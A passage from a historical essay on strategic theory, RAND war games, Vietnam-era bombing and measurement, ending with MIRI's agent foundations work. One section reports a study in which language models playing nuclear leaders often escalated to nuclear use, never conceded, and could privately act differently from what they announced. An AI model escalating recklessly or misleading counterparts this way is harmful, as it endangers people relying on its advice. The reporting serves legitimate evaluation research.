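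Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist, objected to the strategists' idea of rationality. In a review of Schelling's book, which Field quotes, he pointed out that no rational argument leads two players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. To cooperate, they need something like trust or solidarity, but strategists who accepted risks based on bluff and intimidation would not accept risks based on trust. Schelling later wrote an unusually angry review of a book by Rapoport, complaining that it failed to distinguish good strategic theory from bad.

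Schelling had a better reply in his surprise-attack game, where each side prefers peace to a successful attack. Neither has to sacrifice anything for the other, but each needs some confidence that the other won't attack. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only when mistaken attacks are likely enough. Where trust was missing, Schelling suggested learning from the ancients, who exchanged hostages. He saw the balance of terror as a modern version of that practice, with whole populations as the hostages.

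### The war that strict theory predicted

Field takes Rapoport's argument further. Von Neumann saw the nuclear standoff as a prisoner's dilemma in which attacking was always the better choice. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" he argued. He was certain there would be a nuclear war. None came in four decades of Cold War, and Field concludes that the theory failed because people are not purely rational and self-regarding, and have inhibitions against striking first.

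Field thinks Schelling's use of retaliation does not solve the problem. If a submarine commander learns that an attack has destroyed New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, killing thirty million Soviet citizens will not bring anyone back. If both governments are rational and care only about themselves, neither should believe the other's threat to retaliate, so neither threat should deter.

However, a threat of retaliation can deter an attacker who thinks retaliation is unlikely. Suppose a government values an unanswered first strike at 20, peace at 0 and an answered strike at −100. It will prefer peace if the chance of retaliation is more than one in six. Anger or a standing order could easily make retaliation that likely, and a rational attacker would take the risk seriously. This partly supports Field, because the theory then depends on a fact about human behavior that the mathematics does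 not provide. It also means that the attacker can be deterred without any special inhibition.

The dispute is largely about payoffs. Von Neumann's conclusion holds only if striking first is better than peace. During the 1961 Berlin crisis, when the United States had about ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, an official named Carl Kaysen developed a plan for an American first strike. He estimated that five to thirteen million Americans might die, and Kennedy's government did not adopt the plan. Field attributes this to a moral or biological inhibition, but a government that valued only American lives could also have rejected the plan.

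We can't tell from the absence of war which of these explanations is right, or whether it was luck. Most game theorists explain cooperation with repeated games, as Nash did with the cooperation between Alchian and Williams. Field thinks this is a poor model of nuclear war because there might be no later rounds after the first attack.

In the late 1980s the political scientist Robert Powell modeled crises in which governments move in turn and can back down as well as escalate or attack. He showed that an advantage in striking first need not make a crisis unstable, because a government that fears an attack may prefer to back down, an option Ellsberg's formula doesn't include. Powell's models are more complete, but they still depend on assumptions about what each government wants and what it believes about the other.

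### When the numbers mattered

Some of the advice did not depend on exact payoffs. If peace is better than striking first, and striking first is better than being struck, then anything that makes a first strike less rewarding or being struck less terrible raises the critical risk. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the critical risk unchanged. A planner could therefore recommend protected missiles without assigning a number to the value of a city, although the recommendation did not show how much to spend on them.

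Numbers mattered when a change had opposing effects. The exposed missiles in Europe made striking first slightly less attractive to the Soviets and being struck much worse for them. In the table above, the critical risk fell from 0.60 to 0.41. If the missiles had been sturdy enough to cut the value of a Soviet first strike to −95 instead of −62, the critical risk would have risen to 0.63. Ellsberg's conclusion therefore depended on a judgment that few of the missiles would survive. Engineers could at least investigate that judgment, but nobody had a comparable way to check McNamara's figure of a quarter of the Soviet population.

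Schelling's bargaining theory gave the least guidance on how to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Generals who wanted an automatic, all-out response could cite his argument for giving up options. Officials who wanted limited strikes could cite his idea of threats that leave something to chance, and those who opposed any nuclear use could call the line between conventional and nuclear weapons a focal point. To choose among these policies, a president would have had to know how Soviet leaders would interpret the first nuclear explosion.

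## War games: from calculated outcomes to human players

Nobody could calculate how Soviet leaders would interpret a nuclear explosion, but RAND's analysts could ask someone who had studied those leaders to play them in a war game.

When a player makes a move that no payoff table covers, such as landing commandos at the minor airfield in Kahn and Mann's example, an umpire must decide whether it succeeds. The result then depends partly on the umpire's judgment and the players' skill, as the U.S. Naval Institute warned in a 1966 article. The organizers get a record of what a few people did on one occasion, how the umpire ruled and, if they asked, the players' reasons, rather than a guaranteed average.

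### The mathematicians' Cold War

RAND's mathematicians wanted human players but as little umpiring as possible. In 1954 Alexander Mood, Olaf Helmer and their colleagues developed a "Cold War Game". Over two weeks, the players jointly ran nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, acquire foreign bases, organize sabotage and go to war, and fixed rules determined the consequences. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs the game's history from RAND's archives.

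Helmer thought political experts should help build the model but should not use "intuitive judgment" in applying it. He described a player as "something like an analogue computer", which receives stimuli from an artificial environment and produces decisions. He hoped that if the players imitated other countries closely enough, the game would predict the results of an American strategy.

The players were quick to use nuclear weapons. In one early round the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, representing an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries. The final round covered about two years and ended in atomic war.

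Emery suspects that the game was too abstract to make the players feel the horror of what they were doing, though he admits that the reason is uncertain. The rules may also have encouraged them. In one part of the damage table, a hydrogen-bomb attack cost the target 50 percent of its capital, 30 percent of its population and 30 percent of its military strength. This applied only if nobody had hit the attacker earlier that year or the target the year before. Otherwise the losses were 30, 15 and 15 percent. A player who waited to be hit could therefore do only about half as much damage in return. (The heaviest level of attack carried no such condition.)

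RAND's social scientists dismissed the game as unrealistic. Helmer replied that he had not aimed for realism in detail, and he still hoped a game with several players could become the basis for a systems analysis of international politics. RAND concluded that the exercise had been educational but produced no definite scientific results.

### Why Goldhamer and Speier did without scores

Two of the critics, the sociologists Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, built a rival game with their colleagues in the social science division. They left out numerical scoring because they did not believe anyone could say what a political result was worth. Joseph Goldsen, who worked on the game, pointed out that governments value gains and losses on different scales and over different periods. A defeat may later turn out to have been "a blessing in disguise", so even the sign of a payoff can be uncertain when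 the game ends. The mathematicians' scoring still depended on judgment, but it was the judgment of the people who wrote the damage table, and the players could not argue with it. Helmer himself had raised a similar doubt in 1948, when he asked Arrow in what sense countries have utility functions.

In the new game, specialists played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. They submitted each move in writing, with a date, and the referees could ask why they made it and what results they expected. A referee could reject a move that a real government would have no power to make, and the player could dispute the ruling. Referees also controlled who learned of a move, and could leak part of it or spread false information. A separate team played "Nature" and introduced famines, inventions, riots and the deaths of important people. After a sequence of moves, the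 referees could return to an earlier point and try a different sequence.

The non-American teams had to do what they thought their governments would do. The American team could try any strategy, so the game could test policies that the U.S. government had not considered.

The division played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two lasted a few days each, while the last took thirteen people, including three senior State Department officers, a month of nearly full-time work. In one round the Soviet team modernized its forces but avoided dramatic aggression. This strained NATO more than a threat might have, because the European players refused to pay for new weapons until someone convinced them that the strategy for defending Europe made sense. Their discussion led to an analysis of how the allies might share nuclear weapons, which Goldsen considered one of the game's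 most useful products.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds. W. P. Davison, another RAND social scientist, wrote that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they had to make the decisions. Emery argues that realism engaged the players' emotions and so their moral judgment. Davison's account supports this, but the comparison with the mathematicians' game can't establish it, because the two games also differed in rules, players, length and the power of their referees. Two of the four rounds were also only short trials.

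Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, claimed that the method could educate the players, test a strategy before it was tried in the real world, and point to problems that needed research.

### From RAND to the Pentagon

Davison took the game to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield adopted it. In *Political Gaming* (1959), a paper for the Army War College, Bloomfield admitted that the idea of grown men playing such games still raised eyebrows. Emery cites Reid Pauly's study of 26 political-military games played by diplomats, officers and civilian strategists from 1958 to 1972. Players used nuclear weapons in only two of the games. They seldom said that doing so would be immoral, and talked more about deterrence, practicality and reputation.

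Schelling also ran crisis games for officials, including games about Berlin in 1961. He valued them because even a careful person cannot list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent can bring up some of those things.

The best-known government games of this kind were the Joint Chiefs of Staff's SIGMA series, which explored American involvement in Vietnam from 1962 to 1967. According to the archive summary of the *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the Joint War Games Agency ran that game from April 6 to 9, 1964, to test proposed American strategies in an escalating conflict. Three teams of about 15 people, drawn from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies, made two moves. The game used free adjudication, in which umpires decide the results by judgment instead of looking them up in a table. Kempster (1985) reported in the Los Angeles Times article *1964 U.S. War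 Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that senior officials played again in late summer, a few months before the United States began its sustained bombing of North Vietnam.

*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes much the same pattern throughout the series. The American team tried to bomb North Vietnam into giving way, the bombing failed, and the war dragged on while support at home became a problem. In 1962 the opposing team said it meant to win "even though it might take years", while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing. The American plan relied on the enemy giving up once its losses were high enough, but the opposing players had no intention of doing so.

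The games were weaker evidence about how much bombing North Vietnam could withstand. In 1964 the game's director wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment from air and commando raids, but in the version Schneider and Ganz quote, he was referring to raids South Vietnam could carry out. American bombers could do far more damage. Under free adjudication, the bombing also failed partly because the umpires thought it would. Repeating the game with new players did not make the umpires' opinion independent of what Washington's experts already believed.

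### How officials treated SIGMA

In 1964 George Ball, the undersecretary of state, asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air strikes on North Vietnam when a recent war game had shown that they would not work. John McCone, the director of the CIA, recorded that the games had reduced his confidence in bombing.

General LeMay, who had rejected RAND's ground-refueling plan a decade earlier and now headed the Air Force, was among those who called the games biased, and critics said they did not give "sufficient weight to airpower". McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, was also dismissive. McNamara thought the games put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. Schneider and Ganz found evidence that officials discussed the games at the State Department and the National Security Council, but none that the results got past McNamara to President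 Johnson.

The critics' complaint about the umpires had some merit, but a biased game can still raise a good question. The officials could have asked their intelligence analysts what North Vietnam would do if bombing did not break its will. Damage calculations could not answer that question because they measured only what the bombs destroyed.

SIGMA does not prove that such games can forecast wars, because people remember the games that came true. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) made a fairer check on a different RAND game. (Paxson had led the rejected bomber study.) In 1962, as an orientation exercise, players had planned American and Soviet forces for the next ten years, and had done so six times. The real forces diverged from the game's for four main reasons: unforeseen changes of policy, unforeseen technology, too few choices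 in the game, and players who scrapped old weapons and built new ones faster than any bureaucracy could.

A single play of a war game can reveal a move that planners overlooked or an assumption they hadn't noticed making, just as one counterexample can refute a general claim. But it can't show how likely the move is. If the opposing team chooses to fight on for years, the planners learn that this possibility is worth investigating, but they still have to find out whether the real enemy would do it.

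### Replacing the players

Analysts who wanted to run a game more than once had to choose between a free-form game and a rigid one. According to *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971), nobody could replicate a free-form game, while a rigid game left no room for interesting ideas that its designers had not included.

In the 1980s RAND tried to avoid this choice by automating the players. The Defense Department had concluded that its analysis of nuclear strategy was often shallow, and in 1979 it asked for new methods. The project became known as the RAND Strategy Assessment System. Davis and Winnefeld (1983) wrote in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* that games with human teams were slow, undisciplined and impossible to reproduce, and covered only one scenario at a time. They wanted to keep the rich setting of such a game while controlling the variables,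 as in a scientific experiment.

A program called Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union, and Blue Agent made them for the United States. Scenario Agent decided what other countries would do, such as whether an ally would allow the use of its bases. A fourth program, Force Agent, tracked military units and calculated the results of combat. The agents followed written rules of thumb and chose among war plans that military experts had prepared. Unlike STROP, which compared fixed plans, they could revise their strategies as a war went on.

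Before deciding, Blue could run a smaller game inside the main one to predict Red's response. Blue's model of Red could be wrong. If it wrongly predicted that Red would back down when American troops arrived in Iran, for example, Blue would send the troops, Red would attack them, and the war would spread. An analyst could trace the misjudgment to a particular rule. The team also built alternative versions of each superpower, which it called Ivan 1, Ivan 2, Sam 1, Sam 2 and so on. An analyst could replace one Ivan with another, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the outcome changed.

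This was an improvement on asking different people to play and guessing why they acted differently. However, the agents could only make moves allowed by the rules and plans their designers had written. The system could show how much an assumption mattered, but it was less likely than a human opponent to reveal one that nobody had thought to write down.

### A base of sand

Automation also depended on the models that determined who won each battle. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017), John Stockfisch told RAND in 1975 that many model builders should turn to empirical research because so little was known about real combat. In *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), Paul Davis and Blumenthal made a similar complaint about the Defense Department's combat models in general. Davis knew the field well, having directed RAND's automated war-gaming project.

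Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, recalled that some readers had reacted very badly to the 1991 paper. He objected in particular to models that counted tanks and firing rates but ignored leadership, trust and determination because nobody could measure them. Suppose a model multiplies a unit's firepower by a factor for its morale. Leaving morale out is the same as setting that factor to 1, which is itself an estimate and usually a poor one. Davis thought such factors could change the strength of a force by as much as two to one, enough to reverse the result of a close battle.

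He also criticized planners for relying on standard scenarios. In the late 1970s many analysts recommended eliminating light divisions because mechanized ones did better in simulations of a war in central Europe. In the 1980s analysts of the Persian Gulf concentrated so heavily on a Soviet attack that they were unprepared for one by Iraq. RAND's automated system had the same problem. Whichever version of Ivan it ran, its early experiments began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, the threat that everyone already had in mind.

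### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can now replace the human players with language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can explain a move in ordinary words. The models don't need a rule for every situation, and they cost far less than a month of senior officials' time.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next action, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They picked from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program had a small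 chance of replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

Payne reports the results as percentages. Each model filled 14 seats (12 against rivals and two against itself), so the percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Model | Nuclear threats or signals | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes, or worse | All-out nuclear war |
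|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight games with a deadline and won six of them, whereas it used them in one of the six games without a deadline and lost all four of those it played against rivals. Payne concludes that a model can look safe under one time frame and become dangerous under another, so testers should vary the time frame. That seems sensible, although the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two effects.

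The rules also affected the outcomes, as they had in the mathematicians' game at RAND. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from the accident rule, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a wider but still limited nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" because it often described unpredictability as a strategy, but the instructions had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable.

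Payne's games had no human players. The MIT games are an imperfect comparison because they had different crises and rules, and their players faced colleagues across a table. Two of those 26 games involved nuclear use, which makes the models look reckless. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues offers a closer comparison because it gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

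### What more runs can fix

Repetition does fix one of the old weaknesses, the small number of games. Even if the 26 MIT games had all been plays of a single crisis, two cases of nuclear use would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 25 percent. With 200 cases in 2,600 plays, the range would shrink to between 7 and 9 percent. Payne ran only 21 games, fewer than MIT, so his study doesn't yet take advantage of how easy it is to run more.

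The narrower range would still describe only how often those players use nuclear weapons under those rules. If the rules make concessions useless or set the accident rate too high, 2,600 plays will give a precise estimate for an unrealistic game. The players are also less varied than the number of runs implies. A thousand games with one model are more like a thousand interviews with the same person than a survey of a thousand people, and a tendency from the model's training will appear in all of them.

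Researchers could make better use of cheap runs by changing one thing at a time, as Davis and Winnefeld did with their Ivans and Sams. They could play the same crisis with and without a deadline, turn off the accidents, or reward a negotiated settlement as highly as a victory. A result that survived all of these changes would not depend on any one of them, but researchers would still need human players or historical cases to find out whether human leaders would act the same way.

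The evidence is more direct when people want to learn about the model itself. An officer who plays a Soviet leader stands in for someone else, but a model that advises a government in a crisis may be the same one that researchers tested. Researchers would then need to know whether it behaves the same way in a real crisis.

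## Vietnam: graduated pressure and numerical targets

Robert McNamara thought the SIGMA war games put emotion ahead of calculation. He had already made RAND's kind of calculation routine at the Pentagon. Before he became defense secretary in 1961, according to American Heritage, officials had relied on intuition, bargaining between the services and congressional politics. McNamara hired Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics division, as comptroller, and Hitch introduced program budgeting, which grouped spending by purpose and projected it several years ahead. Polaris missiles had previously competed with destroyers for the Navy's money. The new budget listed Polaris with the Air Force's bombers and missiles, which had the same job, so McNamara could compare their costs.

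Alain Enthoven, an economist who had spent four years at RAND, ran the new Systems Analysis office. *Too Little McNamara?*, Lawrence Barrett's 1971 book review in Time, describes the office's basic task as estimating how many weapons and forces the country needed, and how good they had to be, given their missions and costs. RAND had worked on such problems since the bomber studies. In Vietnam, McNamara also had to judge what would make an enemy government change its mind, and whether a war without front lines was going well.

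### Bombing as a message

By early 1965 the government of South Vietnam was close to collapse. It was fighting the National Liberation Front, insurgents Americans called the Viet Cong, and their North Vietnamese allies. On March 2 the United States began Operation Rolling Thunder, the sustained bombing of the North, which planners first intended to last eight weeks, according to Rolling Thunder Remembered's *Operation Rolling Thunder*.

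In the first week, American aircraft bombed on only one day, attacking one ammunition depot well south of Hanoi. They again bombed on only one day in the second week, then flew more often and further north in the third. According to *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2024), North Vietnam had one steel mill, one cement factory and fewer than ten power plants, and President Johnson's advisers hoped that its leader, Ho Chi Minh, would stop supporting the insurgents as the bombing moved closer, to save what industry he had.

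The journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Johnson and McNamara adopted this concept from Thomas Schelling in early 1964. It plainly resembles Schelling's argument that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly and "can only make people behave to avoid it". Schelling published that passage in *Arms and Influence* in 1966, after the bombing had begun, but his earlier work on bargaining was well known, and his friend John McNaughton was advising McNamara on Vietnam.

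Schelling's theory also set conditions that Rolling Thunder didn't meet. The house buyer in his example names an exact price, so the seller knows what will close the deal. In *Arms and Influence*, he argued that forcing an enemy to act is harder than deterring it, because the enemy must know what to do and by when, and must expect the pain to stop if it complies. American officials disagreed about what the bombing was for. Some wanted to frighten Hanoi, some to cut the insurgents' supplies, and some to raise morale in South Vietnam. Johnson stopped the bombing completely eight times, for reasons ranging from inviting negotiations to observing Buddha's birthday, so North Vietnamese leaders could not easily tell what a pause meant.

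The theory also didn't specify how much pain would be enough. Suppose the leaders in Hanoi value winning the South at 100 units, think they have a 60 percent chance of winning if they fight on, and expect the bombing to do 30 units of harm. Fighting on is then worth 60 − 30 = 30 to them, so they continue. An American planner who thinks they value winning at only 40 will calculate 24 − 30 = −6 and expect them to give up. When they don't, the planner can't tell from the theory whether the estimate of 40 was wrong or the bombing has been too light.

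### Who wanted gradual bombing

In *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War*, Rosen (1982) used the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, to trace when officials began to think in terms of signals. In 1962 officials mostly wrote about night patrols, the misuse of air power, and the need to hold territory after clearing it, rather than signals. But when they considered larger risks, they talked more about the message an action would send. In October 1961, for example, General Maxwell Taylor recommended sending 6,000 to 8,000 combat troops mainly to show commitment. McNamara objected that so small a force would not convince the other side "that we mean business".

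By 1964 this way of thinking had become dominant. McNamara had estimated that 208,000 American troops would be needed to make a difference. Johnson was unwilling either to send them or to lose South Vietnam, and Rosen argues that signals let him avoid the choice without committing much. A review committee under General Victor Krulak had warned that the communist leaders would not respond to coercion unless the damage was very great.

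Rosen shows that officials talked as the theorists did, but he doesn't show that the theory led them to bomb gradually. Johnson had other reasons for doing so. He feared that heavy bombing would bring China into the war, as had happened in Korea, or would even bring in the Soviet Union. He also wanted to keep Congress's attention on his social programs and to avoid looking like a bully to poorer countries. According to *The Air Wars in Vietnam*, the belief that North Vietnam would back down came from the Cuban missile crisis, in which the Soviet Union had retreated. Air Force commanders shared that belief, although they wanted an intense attack lasting about three weeks. Their own doctrine, which dated from before the Second World War, held that bombers could break a nation's will by destroying its industry.

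### What the bombing did

Officials soon lost faith in the signal. By early April, after six missions, McGeorge Bundy was urging Johnson to put more effort into the ground war. From July, the main purpose of the bombing was to limit the supplies reaching enemy forces in the South.

Bombing supplies could not work well against the way communist forces were fighting in South Vietnam. Their battalions fought on average one day in thirty and needed only 34 tons of supplies a day from outside the South. North Vietnam was importing about 5,700 tons a day and could have handled 17,200. In 1967, Defense Department analysts estimated that unrestricted bombing of supply facilities and mining the harbors would cut that capacity to 7,200 tons, still more than the country was using. It is therefore hard to accept the air commanders' complaint that Johnson's restrictions had ruined the campaign, at least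 for supplies.

By the time Johnson ended Rolling Thunder in November 1968, it had destroyed 65 percent of North Vietnam's oil storage and 59 percent of its power plants. It had also killed an estimated 52,000 civilians, and the United States had lost 921 aircraft. North Vietnam's national product still rose every year, because China and the Soviet Union competed to send aid. Oleg Hoeffding, a RAND analyst, wrote in 1966 that the campaign might have given the regime "a near-ideal mix of intended restraint and accidental gore", meaning that it did too little damage to cripple the country but killed enough people to rally the rest.

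### Counting bodies and flights

Commanders in Vietnam relied heavily on numbers, whereas in earlier wars they could follow progress on a map. CNA, a research organization, identifies three main sources of numbers that McNamara used: body counts, the Hamlet Evaluation System and a series of statistical digests called the Southeast Asia Analysis Reports.

After a fight, a unit reported how many enemy soldiers it had killed, and headquarters added up the reports. The total mattered because American strategy in the South relied on attrition, killing enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced. The officers who supplied the numbers looked more successful when the numbers were high, and they could easily report dead villagers as guerrillas.

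Even an accurate body count would have been a poor guide. If the enemy lost 8,000 soldiers a month and recruited 8,000, the count would look excellent while its army stayed the same size. Enemy commanders could also reduce their losses by fighting less. A reviewer for HistoryNet asks how the Americans could have known whether an enemy who avoided battle was too weak to fight or was waiting for a better moment.

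The air war's version of the body count was the number of sorties (single flights by one aircraft). In April 1966 Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, divided North Vietnam into bombing zones, and the Navy and the Air Force began competing to fly the most sorties in theirs. That month Sharp said he meant to reach the year's planned sortie total despite a shortage of bombs. A commander with 100 tons of bombs could send 25 aircraft with four tons each or 50 with two. The second plan would double the sortie count and expose twice as many aircraft to enemy fire without dropping any more bombs. One Navy pilot said he had orders to attack the heavily defended Thanh Hoa bridge with only his cannon and no bombs.

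### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System, begun in January 1967 at McNamara's request, was a more careful attempt at measurement. Each month the American adviser in each district graded all its hamlets on standard criteria covering security, politics, the economy and social services. Staff in the provincial capital reviewed the grades, and computers in Saigon combined them. Programmers eventually added a "Bayesian Score", according to the software notes *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, but the calculation still depended on what the advisers had seen.

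In August 1967 the Army sent outside researchers to check the advisers' work. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, compared the advisers' grades with those of villagers, hamlet chiefs and the team's own analysts. They could test only whether different observers agreed, because nobody had an independent measure of how far the government controlled a hamlet. They judged the system basically sound for following trends in security across a district or the country. They were less confident about its development scores and about grades for individual hamlets.

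The comparison with the analysts covered 28 advisers.

| Advisers | Agreed with analysts | Graded higher | Graded lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could speak some Vietnamese | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| Could not | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Had fewer than 40 hamlets | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Had 40 to 79 hamlets | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Had 80 or more hamlets | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Pool and colleagues found no sign that advisers were inflating their grades, and the grades did not rise steadily during an adviser's tour. But seven of the eight disagreements were on the optimistic side. Advisers who could not talk to villagers, or had too many hamlets to visit, may have honestly graded too high because they missed bad news.

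The team also asked whether the grades affected advisers' careers. Provincial officers denied using them to assess performance, and only one of 40 advisers admitted adjusting grades to suit a superior. The Army had hired the researchers, so a few advisers may not have been fully frank. Pool and colleagues still worried that officers might start using the hamlet scores to assess advisers as the scores became more prominent, because the Army had given them no clear standard for those assessments. The team recommended rewarding accuracy and candor instead of progress. It also suggested that an adviser mark a grade with an asterisk when his opinion had changed but the hamlet had not. Half the advisers in the sample had changed some of their predecessor's grades within a month of arriving.

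Even when each hamlet was graded accurately, the total number of people living in secure hamlets could mislead officials. Suppose 10,000 people live in secure hamlets and 10,000 in contested ones. If shelling drives half of the second group into the secure hamlets, the secure share of the population rises from 50 to 75 percent, although the government controls no more territory and may have made 5,000 enemies. The RAND analysts Bing West, Charlie Benoit and David Elliott found something like this in their studies of the provinces. They concluded that American firepower had done more to empty the countryside than to secure it, as the historian Robert Brigham explains in Martini, Brigham and colleagues' *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (2010).

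### "What makes them tick?"

RAND also studied the Viet Cong through interviews. In late 1963 Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official who had worked on RAND's bomber-base study, found money for research into McNamara's question, "Who are the Viet Cong and what makes them tick?" The political scientists Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell led a team that interviewed 145 prisoners, defectors and suspects between July and December 1964, according to RAND's *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964*.

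Zasloff had already written a report from his desk in Washington that followed the accepted view that Hanoi controlled the insurgency. He learned from the interviews that the core of the Viet Cong were disciplined men in their thirties who had lived through the war against France and believed they were fighting for social justice and land for the peasants. The Viet Cong effectively governed much of the countryside. Bombing and shelling angered peasants, and Zasloff and Donnell saw a strong link between firepower and support for the insurgents.

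They briefed General William Westmoreland, the American commander, and then officials in Washington. Brigham calls their report "a bombshell that produced no damage". McNamara and McNaughton shared its pessimism, but it offered no alternative to a bigger war. RAND published it in March 1965, the month Rolling Thunder began and the first American ground troops landed.

Some of RAND's managers wanted findings that officials could act on. Guy Pauker, who oversaw much of this research, decided to look for the Viet Cong's weaknesses and gave the project to Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union. Within months Gouré reported that air power had little effect on peasants' loyalties and that more of it could help win the war. He said the evidence contained no case of anyone joining the insurgents directly because bombing or shelling had hurt civilians. RAND's research budget for Vietnam then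 rose from $100,000 to $1 million, and much of the new money came from the Air Force.

Gouré's claim was weaker than it sounds. People rarely join a rebellion for one direct reason, and a peasant angered by bombing may hide or feed guerrillas without joining them. Prisoners and defectors are also a poor sample of the insurgents who were still fighting, though Zasloff and Donnell had the same problem.

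Colleagues at RAND attacked both Gouré's methods and his conclusions. Konrad Kellen, whom RAND brought in to repair the project, says in a recording played in Gladwell's podcast *Saigon, 1965* that he quickly found Gouré "extremely partisan". Government studies of the bombing also contradicted Gouré, and RAND eventually removed him as the project's director. By then he had given the Air Force, a major RAND client, several reasons to continue the bombing.

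### Theory, users and the war itself

Enthoven and Smith (1971), in *How Much Is Enough?*, defended systems analysis by arguing that it had little part in running the war. Enthoven's office had a technical role that kept it out of the main decisions, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed its informal studies. Nobody, they wrote, "insisted on systematic efforts to understand, analyze or interpret the war". In one pilot study, the office took the inflated body counts at face value and still found that the enemy had enough men to fight for years. In another, it found that North Vietnam was replacing its bombing losses with less strain than Washington had expected.

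Enthoven and Smith had their own reputations to protect, but these studies are good evidence for their defense. People trained in RAND's methods used numbers to show that attrition would probably fail. But Barrett points out that the bombing study came after the crucial decisions. The defense is also stronger for the office than for McNamara, who had asked for the hamlet survey and relied on the other counts. And the office took some part in the measurement effort by compiling the Southeast Asia Analysis Reports.

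Albert Wohlstetter, who disagreed with American policy in Vietnam, believed the war had suffered from too little thought about ends. In *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* (1968), he wrote that he had often called for "searching critiques of the accepted objectives" in systems analysis. RAND's analysts had learned after Paxson's study to ask whether a criterion represented the real goal, but the officers who counted sorties had no such check on their criterion and target.

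Formal theory probably deserves the smallest share of the blame. Schelling's ideas made a series of small attacks look like a strategy and helped Johnson postpone a harder decision. His theory gave no way to determine Hanoi's breaking point, and the people who used it treated a guess about that point as knowledge. But Johnson's fear of China would probably have led him to bomb gradually anyway, and the Air Force's alternative was based on a doctrine that did not come from game theory.

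Some of the failure had little to do with theory or measurement. South Vietnam went through seven changes of regime in 1964, and none of the governments had broad popular support. Wohlstetter also blamed a false lesson from Korea. American advisers expected another conventional invasion from the north, so they organized about 140,000 South Vietnamese soldiers into large divisions. These divisions were poorly suited to fighting guerrillas, and their commanders became powerful enough to stage coups.

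The largest share of the responsibility belongs to the officials who used the theory and the numbers, because they had repeated warnings from Krulak's committee, the SIGMA games, Zasloff and Donnell, and eventually McNamara's own analysts. One could object, as Richard Barnet of the Institute for Policy Studies argued in 1968, that large bureaucracies escalate whatever their members think. Wohlstetter answered that the United States had held back from many actions it had the resources to take.

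## Agent foundations: its results and their fit to language models

RAND's analysts started with an existing theory of rational choice, and most of their trouble came from applying it to bombers and governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thought the theory itself was incomplete. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build a machine that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the machine lets its programmers correct their mistakes. They found the most problems ready for work in the first area, because nobody could yet define a good decision for a machine that is part of the world it acts on.

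*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner, is this kind of agent. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Under some assumptions it does reasonably well in all of those environments, although no computer could run it.

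Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is smaller than it, so she can't hold a complete model of it. The world may contain copies of her, or people who can predict what she will do. She can modify herself, and might damage her own goals by doing so. She is made of parts, which may work against her. MIRI's researchers wanted to understand Emmy as well as they understood Alexei.

### How to talk yourself out of ten dollars

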